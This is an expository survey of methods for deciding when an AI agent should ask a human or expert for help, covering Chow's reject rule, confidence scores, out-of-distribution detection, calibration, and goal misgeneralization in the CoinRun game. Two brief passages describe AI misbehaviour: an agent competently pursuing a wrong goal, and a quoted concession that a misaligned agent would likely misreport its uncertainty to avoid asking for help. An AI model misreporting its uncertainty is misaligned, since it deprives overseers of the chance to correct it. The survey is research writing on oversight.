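# When an agent should ask a human for help: probability-based, out-of-distribution detection and reinforcement learning approaches

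## The decision to ask for help

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions one after another to carry out a task. It may be a program that plays a video game, a robot that sorts parts, or a language model that books flights. Many agents can ask a human or a stronger system to make a decision for them. This help prevents mistakes, but it takes the helper's time and may delay the task, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask.

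Several fields have worked on such rules. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule by which a pattern recognizer can decline to classify an input. Machine learning researchers continue that work under the names "reject option" and "learning to defer", and roboticists study a close relative as "shared autonomy". In research on user interfaces, Horvitz argued in 1999 that a program should weigh costs and benefits before it engages its user, as Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) recount in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*

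### The novice, the expert and the coordination policy

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem in a way that covers most of these cases, and introduces a benchmark of game and robot tasks based on this definition. The *novice* is the agent that acts by default. The *expert* is the human or stronger system that the novice can ask for help (called a "mentor" or "supervisor" in other papers). A *coordination policy* decides at each time step which of the two acts.

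Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score. A *state* is the situation at one time step, such as the picture on the game screen. A *reward* is the number that the environment returns after an action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run of the task. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A neural network used as the policy outputs one raw number, called a *logit*, for each action. The *softmax* function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "right", "jump" and "left" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

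In Danesh and colleagues' set-up, the novice first computes the action it would take. The coordination policy then receives the state and the novice's internal computations, and decides whether the novice or the expert acts. It has no access to the expert's internal computations, which is realistic if the expert is a human or a commercial model behind an interface. The *help cost* is the amount subtracted from the reward whenever the expert acts. Danesh and colleagues set it as a fraction of the average reward per step that the expert earns alone. If the fraction is 1, a novice that always asks for help ends up with a total reward of about zero. The *ask rate* is the share of time steps on which the novice asks for help.

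### Asking for an action, asking a question, handing over control

The simplest request is for a single action. The expert chooses the action for the current step, and the coordination policy decides again at the next step whether to ask. If the novice hands over control instead, the expert keeps acting until control is returned. The coordination policies of Danesh and colleagues also decide when to return control, whereas most earlier systems could only hand it to the expert.

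How long the expert stays in charge matters because each switch of control adds its own burden. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a method for robots that learn from a human supervisor, measures the supervisor's burden as the number of switches times the sum of the delay that a switch causes and the number of actions the human then takes. If each switch causes a delay of five time steps, ten interventions of three actions each create a burden of 10 × (5 + 3) = 80 steps, while two interventions of fifteen actions each create a burden of 2 × (5 + 15) = 40 steps, although both involve thirty human actions. The method therefore makes it harder for the robot to regain control than to keep it, which yields longer but fewer interventions. duo-ai's *Problem setting*, the documentation of a software package for such experiments, likewise lists one penalty for each step on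 which the expert acts and another for each switch of control.

Asking a question is different, because the expert supplies information and the novice still has to act on it. *HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that work with people, distinguishes clarification, which changes the agent's input, from control, which changes which actions go ahead. The difference affects what help is worth. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its answer may not be worth the fee if the novice adopts it unchanged, but it is useful to a novice that has learned to subtract the error.

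Wang and colleagues' model assigns separate penalties to interrupting the human, taking up time for an answer, and leaving the task unfinished. An agent can continue with other parts of its task while it waits for an answer, and can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An agent with other work to do therefore loses less by waiting, and can be better off asking earlier than an equally uncertain agent with none.

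### The ideal rule

Write V(novice) for the return to expect if the novice takes the decision in the current state, and V(expert) for the return to expect if the expert takes it. The ideal rule is to ask when

V(expert) − V(novice) > help cost.

Suppose the reward is 10 for a success and 0 for a failure, and that in the current state the novice succeeds 70% of the time and the expert 95%. The expected reward is 7 if the novice acts and 9.5 if the expert does, so help raises it by 2.5. The novice should ask if a request subtracts 2 from the reward, but should act alone if it subtracts 3, even though it will fail 30% of the time.

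The rule compares the novice with the expert, so the novice's weakness alone is not a reason to ask. A novice that succeeds 30% of the time has no reason to ask an expert who would also succeed 30% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues state the same condition for single predictions: a query is worthwhile when it reduces expected loss by more than the fee.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a case in which the human is fallible. A simulated robot has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person first. The right repair carries a penalty of 1. A wrong repair adds 10, because the robot must undo it and start over. A question adds 3, and the human's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, its expected penalty is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it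 asks. At 80% accuracy, the figures are 3.0 and 4.8. The two are equal at an accuracy of about 59%, below which the robot should ask. That threshold falls to 24% if a question adds 6, and if a question adds 10, the robot should never ask.

The two expected returns are more complicated in tasks with many steps, because each must include everything that follows the decision, including later requests and their costs. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, compute them backwards from the end of the task. At each step they compare the expected future cost with the human in control to that with the machine in control, and add the cost of switching. The novice can also ask later. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, account for this with a system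 that compares deferring now with deferring one step later. It may call the doctor early if the machine's next treatment decisions could worsen the patient's long-term outcome, even when the immediate decision looks harmless.

### Chow's rule

Take away the later steps and make the expert infallible, and the ideal rule shrinks to one that needs only the novice's chance of error. Let a correct decision cost nothing and a wrong one cost a loss L. If the novice errs with probability e, acting costs e × L on average. Asking costs the help cost c and nothing more, since the expert is always right. Asking is cheaper when e × L > c, that is, when

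e > c / L.

This is Chow's rule for a fixed loss. If a mistake has a loss of 10 and asking for help has a cost of 2, the novice should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds 20%. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general version, in which different mistakes may have different losses. The classifier should abstain when the expected loss, given the input, exceeds the cost of abstaining.

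If the expert errs with probability f, asking lowers the probability of error from e to f rather than to zero, so the condition for asking becomes e − f > c / L. In the earlier example, the novice errs 30% of the time and the expert 5%, so asking lowers the error rate by 25 percentage points. This justifies asking at a cost of 2, which requires a reduction of more than 20 points, but not at a cost of 3, which requires more than 30.

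To apply Chow's rule, a system only needs a score that falls on the correct side of the threshold, even if the score is wrong as a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes, where asking for help has a penalty of 0.2 and a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. The system should answer when one class has a probability above 0.8, so the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

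Mistakes and interruptions often have no common unit, so a designer may find it easier to limit how often the system abstains, or how many errors it makes when it answers, than to set a penalty for asking. Franc and colleagues proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, a threshold on the expected loss. Hoque and colleagues let the supervisor set a target rate of requests, and their algorithm uses the states the robot has already visited to choose its thresholds.

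### Why the novice cannot simply apply the rule

The ideal rule needs the expected returns of both the novice and the expert, but in a new situation the novice knows neither. It can estimate its own success rate by counting successes in training, but *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use, can make that estimate worthless, and this is when help matters most. The expert's return is at least as hard to estimate. In the hardest version of the problem, which Danesh and colleagues study, the novice masters its training tasks without ever interacting with the expert, then faces unfamiliar tasks with the expert available.

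Chow's rule leaves out the expert's return but still needs the true probability of error. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) warn that the rule is not appropriate when a system estimates its confidence scores from data, as nearly every system does. Pathak and Krishna avoid this problem by measuring each model's accuracy on a separate set of failures and using that figure in the formula. This is sound as long as the failures that occur in use resemble those in the set.

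Knowing the numbers does not guarantee good decisions either. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) reports on seven language models that could consult an expert of stated accuracy at a stated cost. The models could repeat the cost almost without error. Yet when the prompt also gave the expected score from consulting, adding a cost where there had been none raised their rate of asking by between 0.7 and 12 percentage points. The vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not change how often they asked when the cost of a question changed fourfold.

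Practical methods therefore use a measurable substitute for the missing difference in returns, and they fall into three families. Probability-based methods compute a *confidence score* from the novice's own output probabilities or logits and ask for help when the score is low. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection computes a *novelty score*, which measures how unlike the training data an input is, and asks when the score is high. Reinforcement learning trains the coordination policy itself on the reward minus the help cost, so the policy learns from experience when asking increases the reward by more than the help cost.

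### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In a small video game called CoinRun, a novice can badly misjudge its own chances of success. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed one detail by putting the coin at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. They trained a neural network on the screen image with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, until it reliably reached the coin. Then they tested it on levels where the coin could be in any accessible place. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin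 to the end of the level.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every level, so the reward did not favor getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a wrong goal that coincided with the right one in training. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must have the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal. In both definitions, "goal" describes behavior, and the network need not contain a representation of the goal.

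The agent did not completely ignore the coin. It missed the coin less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that would hit it only by accident. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably in the test. But a designer can add such levels only after foreseeing that the coin might move. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that an agent that kept learning on the test levels, without any information about rewards there, came to pursue the coin. Asking for help is a remedy for cases where nobody foresaw the change and the agent does not learn to adapt to it. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests this remedy in the same game.

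Under the ideal rule, the novice in CoinRun should often ask for help. An expert who goes for the coin can expect a return close to 10, while a novice about to run past it can expect close to nothing, so asking would be worthwhile even with a large penalty for each request. The difficulty is that the novice has to estimate its own return. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts the return. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to follow a direction and the critic to value a location, instead of the coin itself. The critic's prediction is the novice's closest approximation to V(novice), but it tracks the wrong feature of the level once the coin moves.

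## Likely error, unfamiliar input and value of help are three different things

Probability-based methods estimate how likely it is that the novice is about to make a mistake. OOD detection estimates how rare the current input was in training, and reinforcement learning estimates how much the expert's help would increase the return. These quantities differ even when measured without error, and in some situations they lead to opposite decisions.

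### The three quantities

The *error probability* is the chance, given the current state, that the novice's next action would be a mistake or, for a classifier, that its label is wrong. An action is a mistake if another available action would earn more of the reward the designer intended. The definition must refer to the designer's intended reward because a novice in CoinRun may assign nearly all its probability to running to the wall, even when the coin is elsewhere.

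The *density* of an input x, written p(x), measures how concentrated the training examples are around x. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the usual method, which classifies an input as an outlier if its density falls below a threshold. The designer can set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of the training distribution lies above it.

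Even a perfectly known density does not settle which inputs are unusual, because density depends on how the inputs are encoded. For example, if the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, values near 0 are rare. If each input is recorded as its square, z = x², the density of z is the density of x divided by the slope of the new encoding, 2x / 2x = 1, so no value of z is rarer than any other. The inputs carry the same information, but the outliers have disappeared. Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable reversible encoding can give the inputs almost any densities. Their example is an image of near-black pixels and a few white ones. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but the near-black pixels spread over a range of colors a thousand times as large as the white pixels do. This makes the two densities equal, and a density threshold picks out one particular dark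 gray instead.

The *value of help* is the difference V(expert) − V(novice) used in the ideal rule. If the novice can also ask later, V(novice) includes that option, so getting help now is worth little while the decision can wait. Of the three quantities, only the value of help depends on how good the expert is and how bad a mistake would be.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance, and *epistemic uncertainty* from a lack of knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) equate the first with the irreducible part of total uncertainty and the second with the reducible part. They quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that figure for lack of data. They note that the source of the doubt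 might not matter if the forecaster has to commit to a forecast. But it matters when the forecaster can call a colleague who has more data, because the colleague can improve the 20% estimate but not the 50% one.

The error probability combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A novice that is wrong half the time may be predicting a random outcome, or it may lack a fact that the expert knows. Density measures neither kind of uncertainty, because it describes the inputs rather than what anyone knows about the right action. It tracks epistemic uncertainty only where knowledge decreases as examples become sparser. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider it misleading to claim in general that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not. The value of help reflects the uncertainty that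 the expert can remove, weighted by the stakes. It can also be high when there is no uncertainty, as when a robot is certain to drop a part that a person could hold.

Whether a novice's uncertainty is reducible or irreducible depends on whom it can ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, recounts an argument by Kirchhof and colleagues about a chatbot that could ask its user a follow-up question. The chatbot's uncertainty is irreducible given only what it has heard so far, but reducible if one counts the answer it could get.

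Bickford Smith and colleagues avoid the two labels by starting from the decision. They define uncertainty as the loss to expect, under one's current beliefs, from the action that looks best:

uncertainty = minimum over actions a of E[loss(a, z)],

where z is the unknown fact and E is the average over its possible values. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, this equals the variance. If every mistake loses L, it equals L times the error probability, which is the left side of Chow's rule. The reducible part is the amount by which new information can be expected to lower it.

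Suppose a shopping agent has to buy a shirt in one of two equally likely sizes, and choosing the wrong one loses 10. Its uncertainty, measured as expected loss, is 5. If the user's answer settles the size, the uncertainty falls to 0, so the question is worth 5. An agent betting on a fair coin with the same loss also has an uncertainty of 5, but asking the user to guess the outcome is worth nothing because the guess doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

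This definition uses the agent's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues stress that the best action under those beliefs can be poor if the beliefs are wrong. An agent that is sure the wall is its goal would compute near-zero uncertainty.

### Six cases

The table applies an exact version of each quantity to six situations with illustrative numbers. The last situation takes up two rows. As in the earlier example of Chow's rule, a mistake loses 10 unless the row gives another figure, a request has a help cost of 2, and the threshold on the error probability is 20% in every row. The expert makes no mistakes, except that they cannot predict a coin toss.

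| Situation | Error probability | Density of the input | Value of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good routes | 0%: act | High: act | 0: act |
| New wallpaper in a familiar room | 5%: act | Low: ask | 0.5: act |
| Moved coin, as the novice reaches it | Near 100%: ask | Zero: ask | Near 10: ask |
| Bet on a fair coin toss | 50%: ask | High: act | 0: act |
| Familiar task that the novice has always done badly | 70%: ask | High: act | 7: ask |
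| Probable slip that loses 1 | 40%: ask | High: act | 0.4: act |
| Improbable mistake that loses 1,000 | 1%: act | High: act | 10: ask |

A policy's action probabilities describe how often it would take each action, not how likely each action is to be right. For example, a novice at a fork may give each of two equally fast corridors a probability of 0.5. A confidence score based on those probabilities would be low and would trigger a request for help, even though the true error probability is zero because neither choice is a mistake.

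If the room has new wallpaper, everything the robot needs is still where it was, but the image differs from every image in training. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives a comparable example with small photographs brightened in steps. A network labeled 93.7% of the original photographs correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at successive levels of brightening. A detector that rejected every photograph at the first level of brightening would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. It is also unclear how much brightening should make a photograph count as out-of-distribution.

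**The moved coin.** No training level had a coin away from the far wall, so a picture of one has zero density under the training distribution, and a perfect novelty score would catch it. Real scores are much less reliable here because only a small yellow object has moved and the rest of the picture is ordinary. A score based on the network's internal features is even less likely to detect the change if, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, those features do not represent the coin at all. Help becomes valuable only once the coin is no longer ahead, because until then running right is correct under either goal and the novice loses nothing by waiting.

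A request for help in predicting a coin toss is wasted if the expert also has to guess. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut, nevertheless recommends that an AI system defer risky decisions to a supervisor, even if the supervisor may choose to take the risk. This makes sense if the supervisor has options that the novice lacks, such as declining the bet, or can better judge whether the risk is acceptable. V(expert) is then higher than V(novice), although neither the expert nor the novice can predict the coin.

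Density doesn't help identify a task that the novice always does badly, because the novice has seen it many times. Even well-trained networks get some familiar inputs wrong. The network that Guérin and colleagues used mislabeled 127 of the 50,000 images in its own training set.

No single threshold on the probability of error can make an agent ask for help at a 1% risk of a fatal mistake but not at a 40% risk of a small one. The general version of Chow's rule solves this by using the expected loss, but someone has to know the loss. It is hardest to know for what Plaut calls irreparable errors, because an agent cannot learn about them by making them.

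### Bad estimates and wrong quantities

A method can fail because it estimates its quantity badly or because that quantity is wrong for the situation. At the fork, the error probability is zero, so a low confidence score is a bad estimate. The request before the coin toss, however, comes from a good estimate of the wrong quantity. More training data or a better network may fix a bad estimate, but a method that measures the wrong quantity will keep making the same mistakes however accurate its estimates become.

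One way to tell the two apart is to test a perfect version of the method, as Guérin and colleagues did for OOD detection. They paired each of three familiar image collections with nine unfamiliar ones and ran two types of network on all 27 pairs. Since they knew which collection every image came from, they could simulate a detector that never confuses familiar and unfamiliar images. They counted how many of the network's errors this detector would catch.

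The simulated detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed objects from none of the known classes, which the network cannot label correctly. Even then, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, for example blurred or subtly manipulated to fool the network. In those tests it also rejected many images that the network had labeled correctly. The detector separated familiar from unfamiliar images perfectly, so all of these failures came from using unfamiliarity to predict error.

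### Whether OOD detection answers the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a different criticism. They argue that the common detectors do not even measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. The argument concerns detectors built from a classifier that has seen only familiar data, and it runs roughly as follows:

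1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.
2. A confidence score measures whether the classifier is unsure which of the known labels to assign.
3. A feature-based score measures whether the input produces unusual features inside the classifier, which has learned only features that help to separate the known classes.
4. Familiar inputs can cause doubt about the label, and unfamiliar inputs can produce confident labels and ordinary features.
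5. Therefore such scores make errors as OOD detectors that no refinement of the scores can remove.

There is strong evidence that doubt about a label differs from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a large labeled collection, that show several objects and so fit several labels. The classifiers' confidence was about as low for these photographs as for unfamiliar images. When one image from each group was compared, the unfamiliar one had the lower confidence score only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. As with the fork with two good routes, low confidence in these cases need not mean that the answer is wrong. Unfamiliar images can also receive high confidence scores. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, and on average more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed.

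To test the claim about features, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and a feature-based score separated dogs from familiar images barely better than chance. The network's training had not required it to tell cats from dogs. Larger networks learn more features, but the problem remains. Li and colleagues also gave a simple classifier the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's error was over 5% on a difficult set of images.

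One repair they consider is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "anything else" examples. It then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. Another repair is to train the network to give uncertain predictions for a large set of outside images. This improved detection on most of their tests but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images. A novice trained this way may ask more often partly because it has become worse at acting alone.

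A third fix is to use only epistemic uncertainty, which is the model's uncertainty about its own parameters. One way to estimate it is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty vanishes as the familiar data grow without limit, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In their small experiment with three classes, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data.

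This objection holds only if the data eventually single out one set of parameters, and they may not. Suppose an agent in CoinRun starts out giving equal odds to "get the coin" and "go right". After a million training levels it would still give them equal odds, because both goals predict the same rewards in every level. If the coin were then moved, the two goals would call for different actions, and the agent would have reason to ask for help. Epistemic uncertainty could therefore detect the moved coin, but only in an agent that still treats both goals as possible, and ordinary training doesn't encourage a network to do that.

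Estimating the density directly does not escape the criticism either. To decide whether an input comes from somewhere new, one needs to compare two densities:

odds that x is new = [p(x | new) / p(x | training)] × [share of new inputs / share of training inputs].

Suppose training inputs follow a bell curve centered on 0 and new inputs follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An input of −3 is rarer in training than an input of 2, with a density of about 0.004 against 0.054. But −3 is about 3,000 times more likely under the training distribution than under the new one, while 2 is about seven times more likely under the new one. A density threshold would therefore flag −3 before 2, although 2 probably came from the new distribution and −3 probably didn't. Le Lan and Dinh also favor ratios of densities, because a ratio stays the same when the encoding changes. Both papers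 acknowledge that using a ratio requires someone to guess in advance what the new inputs will look like.

The best reply to Li and colleagues accepts most of this but rejects the goal they start from. Three years earlier, Guérin and colleagues had argued that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. They call this *out-of-model-scope* detection, where the scope is the set of inputs the model gets right. It can use the existing scores unchanged, but judges them differently. If a monitor flags a familiar photograph that is too blurred to label, that counts as a false alarm in OOD detection but a correct one in error detection. This view is still current in safety engineering. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to camera-based aircraft landing, calls OOD detection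 at best a rough proxy for a model's errors.

The reply answers the objection that confidence scores flag familiar inputs, but not the objection that they miss unfamiliar ones. If a classifier of cats and dogs confidently labels an airplane a cat, its confidence score has failed to flag both an error and an unfamiliar input. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes using the network's internal features to detect such cases. Its monitor discards a prediction if the features the network normally relies on are missing, even when the image looks valid and the output is confident. This might catch the airplane, but it would miss the moved coin if the network never relied on the coin, because all the features it does rely on would still be present.

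Detecting likely errors is not enough for an agent to decide when to ask for help. An error detector would refer a coin toss to the expert, who can't predict it either, and would treat a minor error the same as a fatal one. The agent also needs to estimate which errors the expert would avoid and how much harm those errors would do.

### When nobody can inspect the training data

A novelty score compares the input with training data, which the developers of most large language models do not release. A confidence score requires only the model's output. Plaut argues that when the training data is unavailable, uncertainty is a useful proxy for distribution shift and other risky situations. Even with access to the data, it could be unclear whether an input is unfamiliar, because language models are trained in stages. Plaut points out that a situation may be unfamiliar relative to the later stages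 but familiar relative to the large body of text used in the first.

Uncertainty is a plausible proxy for distribution shift because new situations often make it unclear which action is right. Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and now finds a vase there. Nothing in its training determines whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. If the robot's uncertainty reflected this, it would have a reason to ask without comparing the kitchen with its training data. New wallpaper would leave the right action as clear as before, so it would not trigger a request. Uncertainty could therefore be a better basis for deciding when to ask than a direct measure of shift.

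A real model may be confident even where its training did not settle the answer, and Li and colleagues found that low uncertainty is poor evidence that an input is familiar. Their language model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, was 96.3% accurate on familiar material. When the uncertainty threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, more than 90% of the pairs from each of two other collections also passed as familiar. One of those collections poses the same kind of question as the training data, so many of the model's confident answers there may have been correct. The result is therefore strong evidence against using uncertainty to detect unfamiliar input, but weaker evidence against using it to predict error.

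Many commercial models do not reveal their output probabilities, so Matsnev has the model state its uncertainty in words and numbers in its answer. The model gives separate figures for whether its next action is right and whether the user's request is complete. This approach depends on the model knowing how uncertain it is and reporting that honestly. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking for help.

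## Asking when the agent's own probabilities show doubt

A novice's network computes a logit and a probability for every available action before the novice acts, so a confidence score based on these numbers needs no second network and almost no extra computation. In practice, the novice's highest probability can differ widely from its chance of being right. If the two were equal, one minus the highest probability would be the error probability in Chow's rule.

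### Five confidence scores

Danesh and colleagues test five scores. In the table, z₁ to zₙ are the logits, p₁ to pₙ are the softmax probabilities, and ln is the natural logarithm. The third column uses the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example, and the fourth adds 3 to each.

| Score | Formula | Logits 2, 1, 0 | Logits 5, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | max pᵢ | 0.665 | 0.665 |
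| Margin | highest p − second-highest p | 0.421 | 0.421 |
| Negative entropy | Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | −0.832 | −0.832 |
| Highest logit | max zᵢ | 2 | 5 |
| Log-sum-exp (negative energy) | ln Σ exp(zᵢ) | 2.408 | 5.408 |

Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. With three actions, negative entropy ranges from −1.099, when all three are equally likely, to 0, when one action has all the probability.

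Adding 3 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e³, or about 20. The sum of the exponentials grows by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, and so does any score computed from them. The highest logit and the log-sum-exp both rise by 3. A simple identity connects the three quantities:

ln(highest probability) = highest logit − log-sum-exp.

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, this gives 2 − 2.408 = −0.408, which is the logarithm of 0.665.

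The overall level of the logits may carry information that softmax discards. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier whose highest probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one. The log-sum-exp of the logits was 11.19 for the familiar photograph and 7.11 for the unfamiliar one. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, an average of 51% of images from six unfamiliar collections also passed using the highest probability, compared with 33% using log-sum-exp. The advantage was much smaller across all thresholds. In a random pair of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar one scored higher about 91% of the time with the highest probability and 92% with log-sum-exp.

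Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the log-sum-exp on familiar inputs. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for the logits 2, 1, 0 as for 5, 4, 3. Any link between the level of the logits and familiarity is a by-product of training, and its strength may vary between networks.

Even scores computed from the same probabilities can rank states differently. Suppose a novice assigns its three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in one state, and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in another. The highest probability is the same in both. The margin is lower in the first state (0 against 0.25), but the negative entropy is lower in the second (−1.04 against −0.69). With only two actions, all three scores rank states identically.

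A PPO novice usually samples its action from its probabilities, so it sometimes takes an action with a low probability. Trinh and colleagues therefore also tried using the probability of the sampled action as the score. In the example from the table, this score is 0.09 when the novice samples "left", although the highest probability is still 0.665.

### Choosing a threshold

The scores have different scales, so a threshold of 0.5 does not mean the same thing for each. A common solution is to run the novice on its training tasks, record its score at every time step, and use a percentile of the recorded scores as the threshold. With 1,000 scores, the 20th percentile is roughly the 200th lowest. Danesh and colleagues collect scores from 64 runs, take every tenth percentile as a candidate threshold, and keep the one that yields the most reward in a simulated test.

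If the threshold is set at the 20th percentile of the training scores, the novice will ask for help on about 20% of its steps in use, provided its scores are distributed as they were in training. If the new tasks are confusing and half the scores fall below the threshold, the ask rate rises to 50%, which may be more than the expert can handle. If unfamiliar inputs make the novice more confident, it asks less often when it most needs help.

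An agent's ask rate can stay at 20% even when its environment has changed. Trinh and colleagues set percentile thresholds using ordinary CoinRun levels, then applied them to levels with a moved coin. Each threshold still produced an ask rate very close to its percentile. The novice needed far more help than in training, but its overall level of doubt had not risen.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration lets a designer apply Chow's rule without labeled examples. With the loss of 10 and help cost of 2 from the earlier example, the novice should ask whenever its score is below 0.8.

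*Ranking* is a weaker ability, which requires only that right answers tend to have higher scores than wrong ones. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2025) gives the example of a model whose highest probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and has a score of 0.7 on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which questions to pass on.

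A threshold only divides cases into two groups, so the scores must rank cases correctly but don't need to be calibrated. Suppose a novice's scores are 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and that it is right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time at those scores. Under the assumptions above, it should ask when its true chance of being right is below 80%. If the designer treats the scores as probabilities, the novice will never ask, since all three exceed 0.8. A threshold of 0.98 leads to the same decisions as perfectly calibrated scores would. In general, if accuracy rises with the score, a threshold at the point where accuracy crosses the required level works as well as calibration. The designer needs some labeled examples to find that point. Conformal prediction uses such examples and also gives a guarantee.

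The usual measure of ranking is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for random scores and 100% when every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

### Fifteen chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh tested both abilities in 15 chat models released in 2023 and 2024. Thirteen were open models from the Falcon, Llama, Mistral, SOLAR and Yi families, and two were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The questions came from five multiple-choice collections covering science, common sense, general knowledge, popular misconceptions and ambiguous pronouns. Each model received 21,407 questions in two phrasings, for a total of 642,210 prompts. The main confidence score was the probability the model assigned to the letter it gave as its answer.

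Plaut and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten groups by probability and measured calibration error as the average gap between probability and accuracy across the groups. Most of the models were overconfident, and many gave probabilities above 0.95 to groups in which only about 60% of answers were correct. Models that answered more questions correctly were not better calibrated (correlation −0.07), but they were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones (correlation 0.81).

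The table shows six of the models. The last three columns come from a version of the test in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and the model could abstain for 0. Under these rules, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Plaut and colleagues chose each model's threshold from just 20 labeled questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | AUROC | Points per 100 questions, always answering | Points with abstention | Share abstained |
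|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.4% | 7.8 | 52.5% | −111.8 | −5.7 | 89.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 38.4 | 64.2% | −31.0 | −5.0 | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 22.1 | 75.6% | 2.5 | 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78.4% | 22.4 | 81.7% | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
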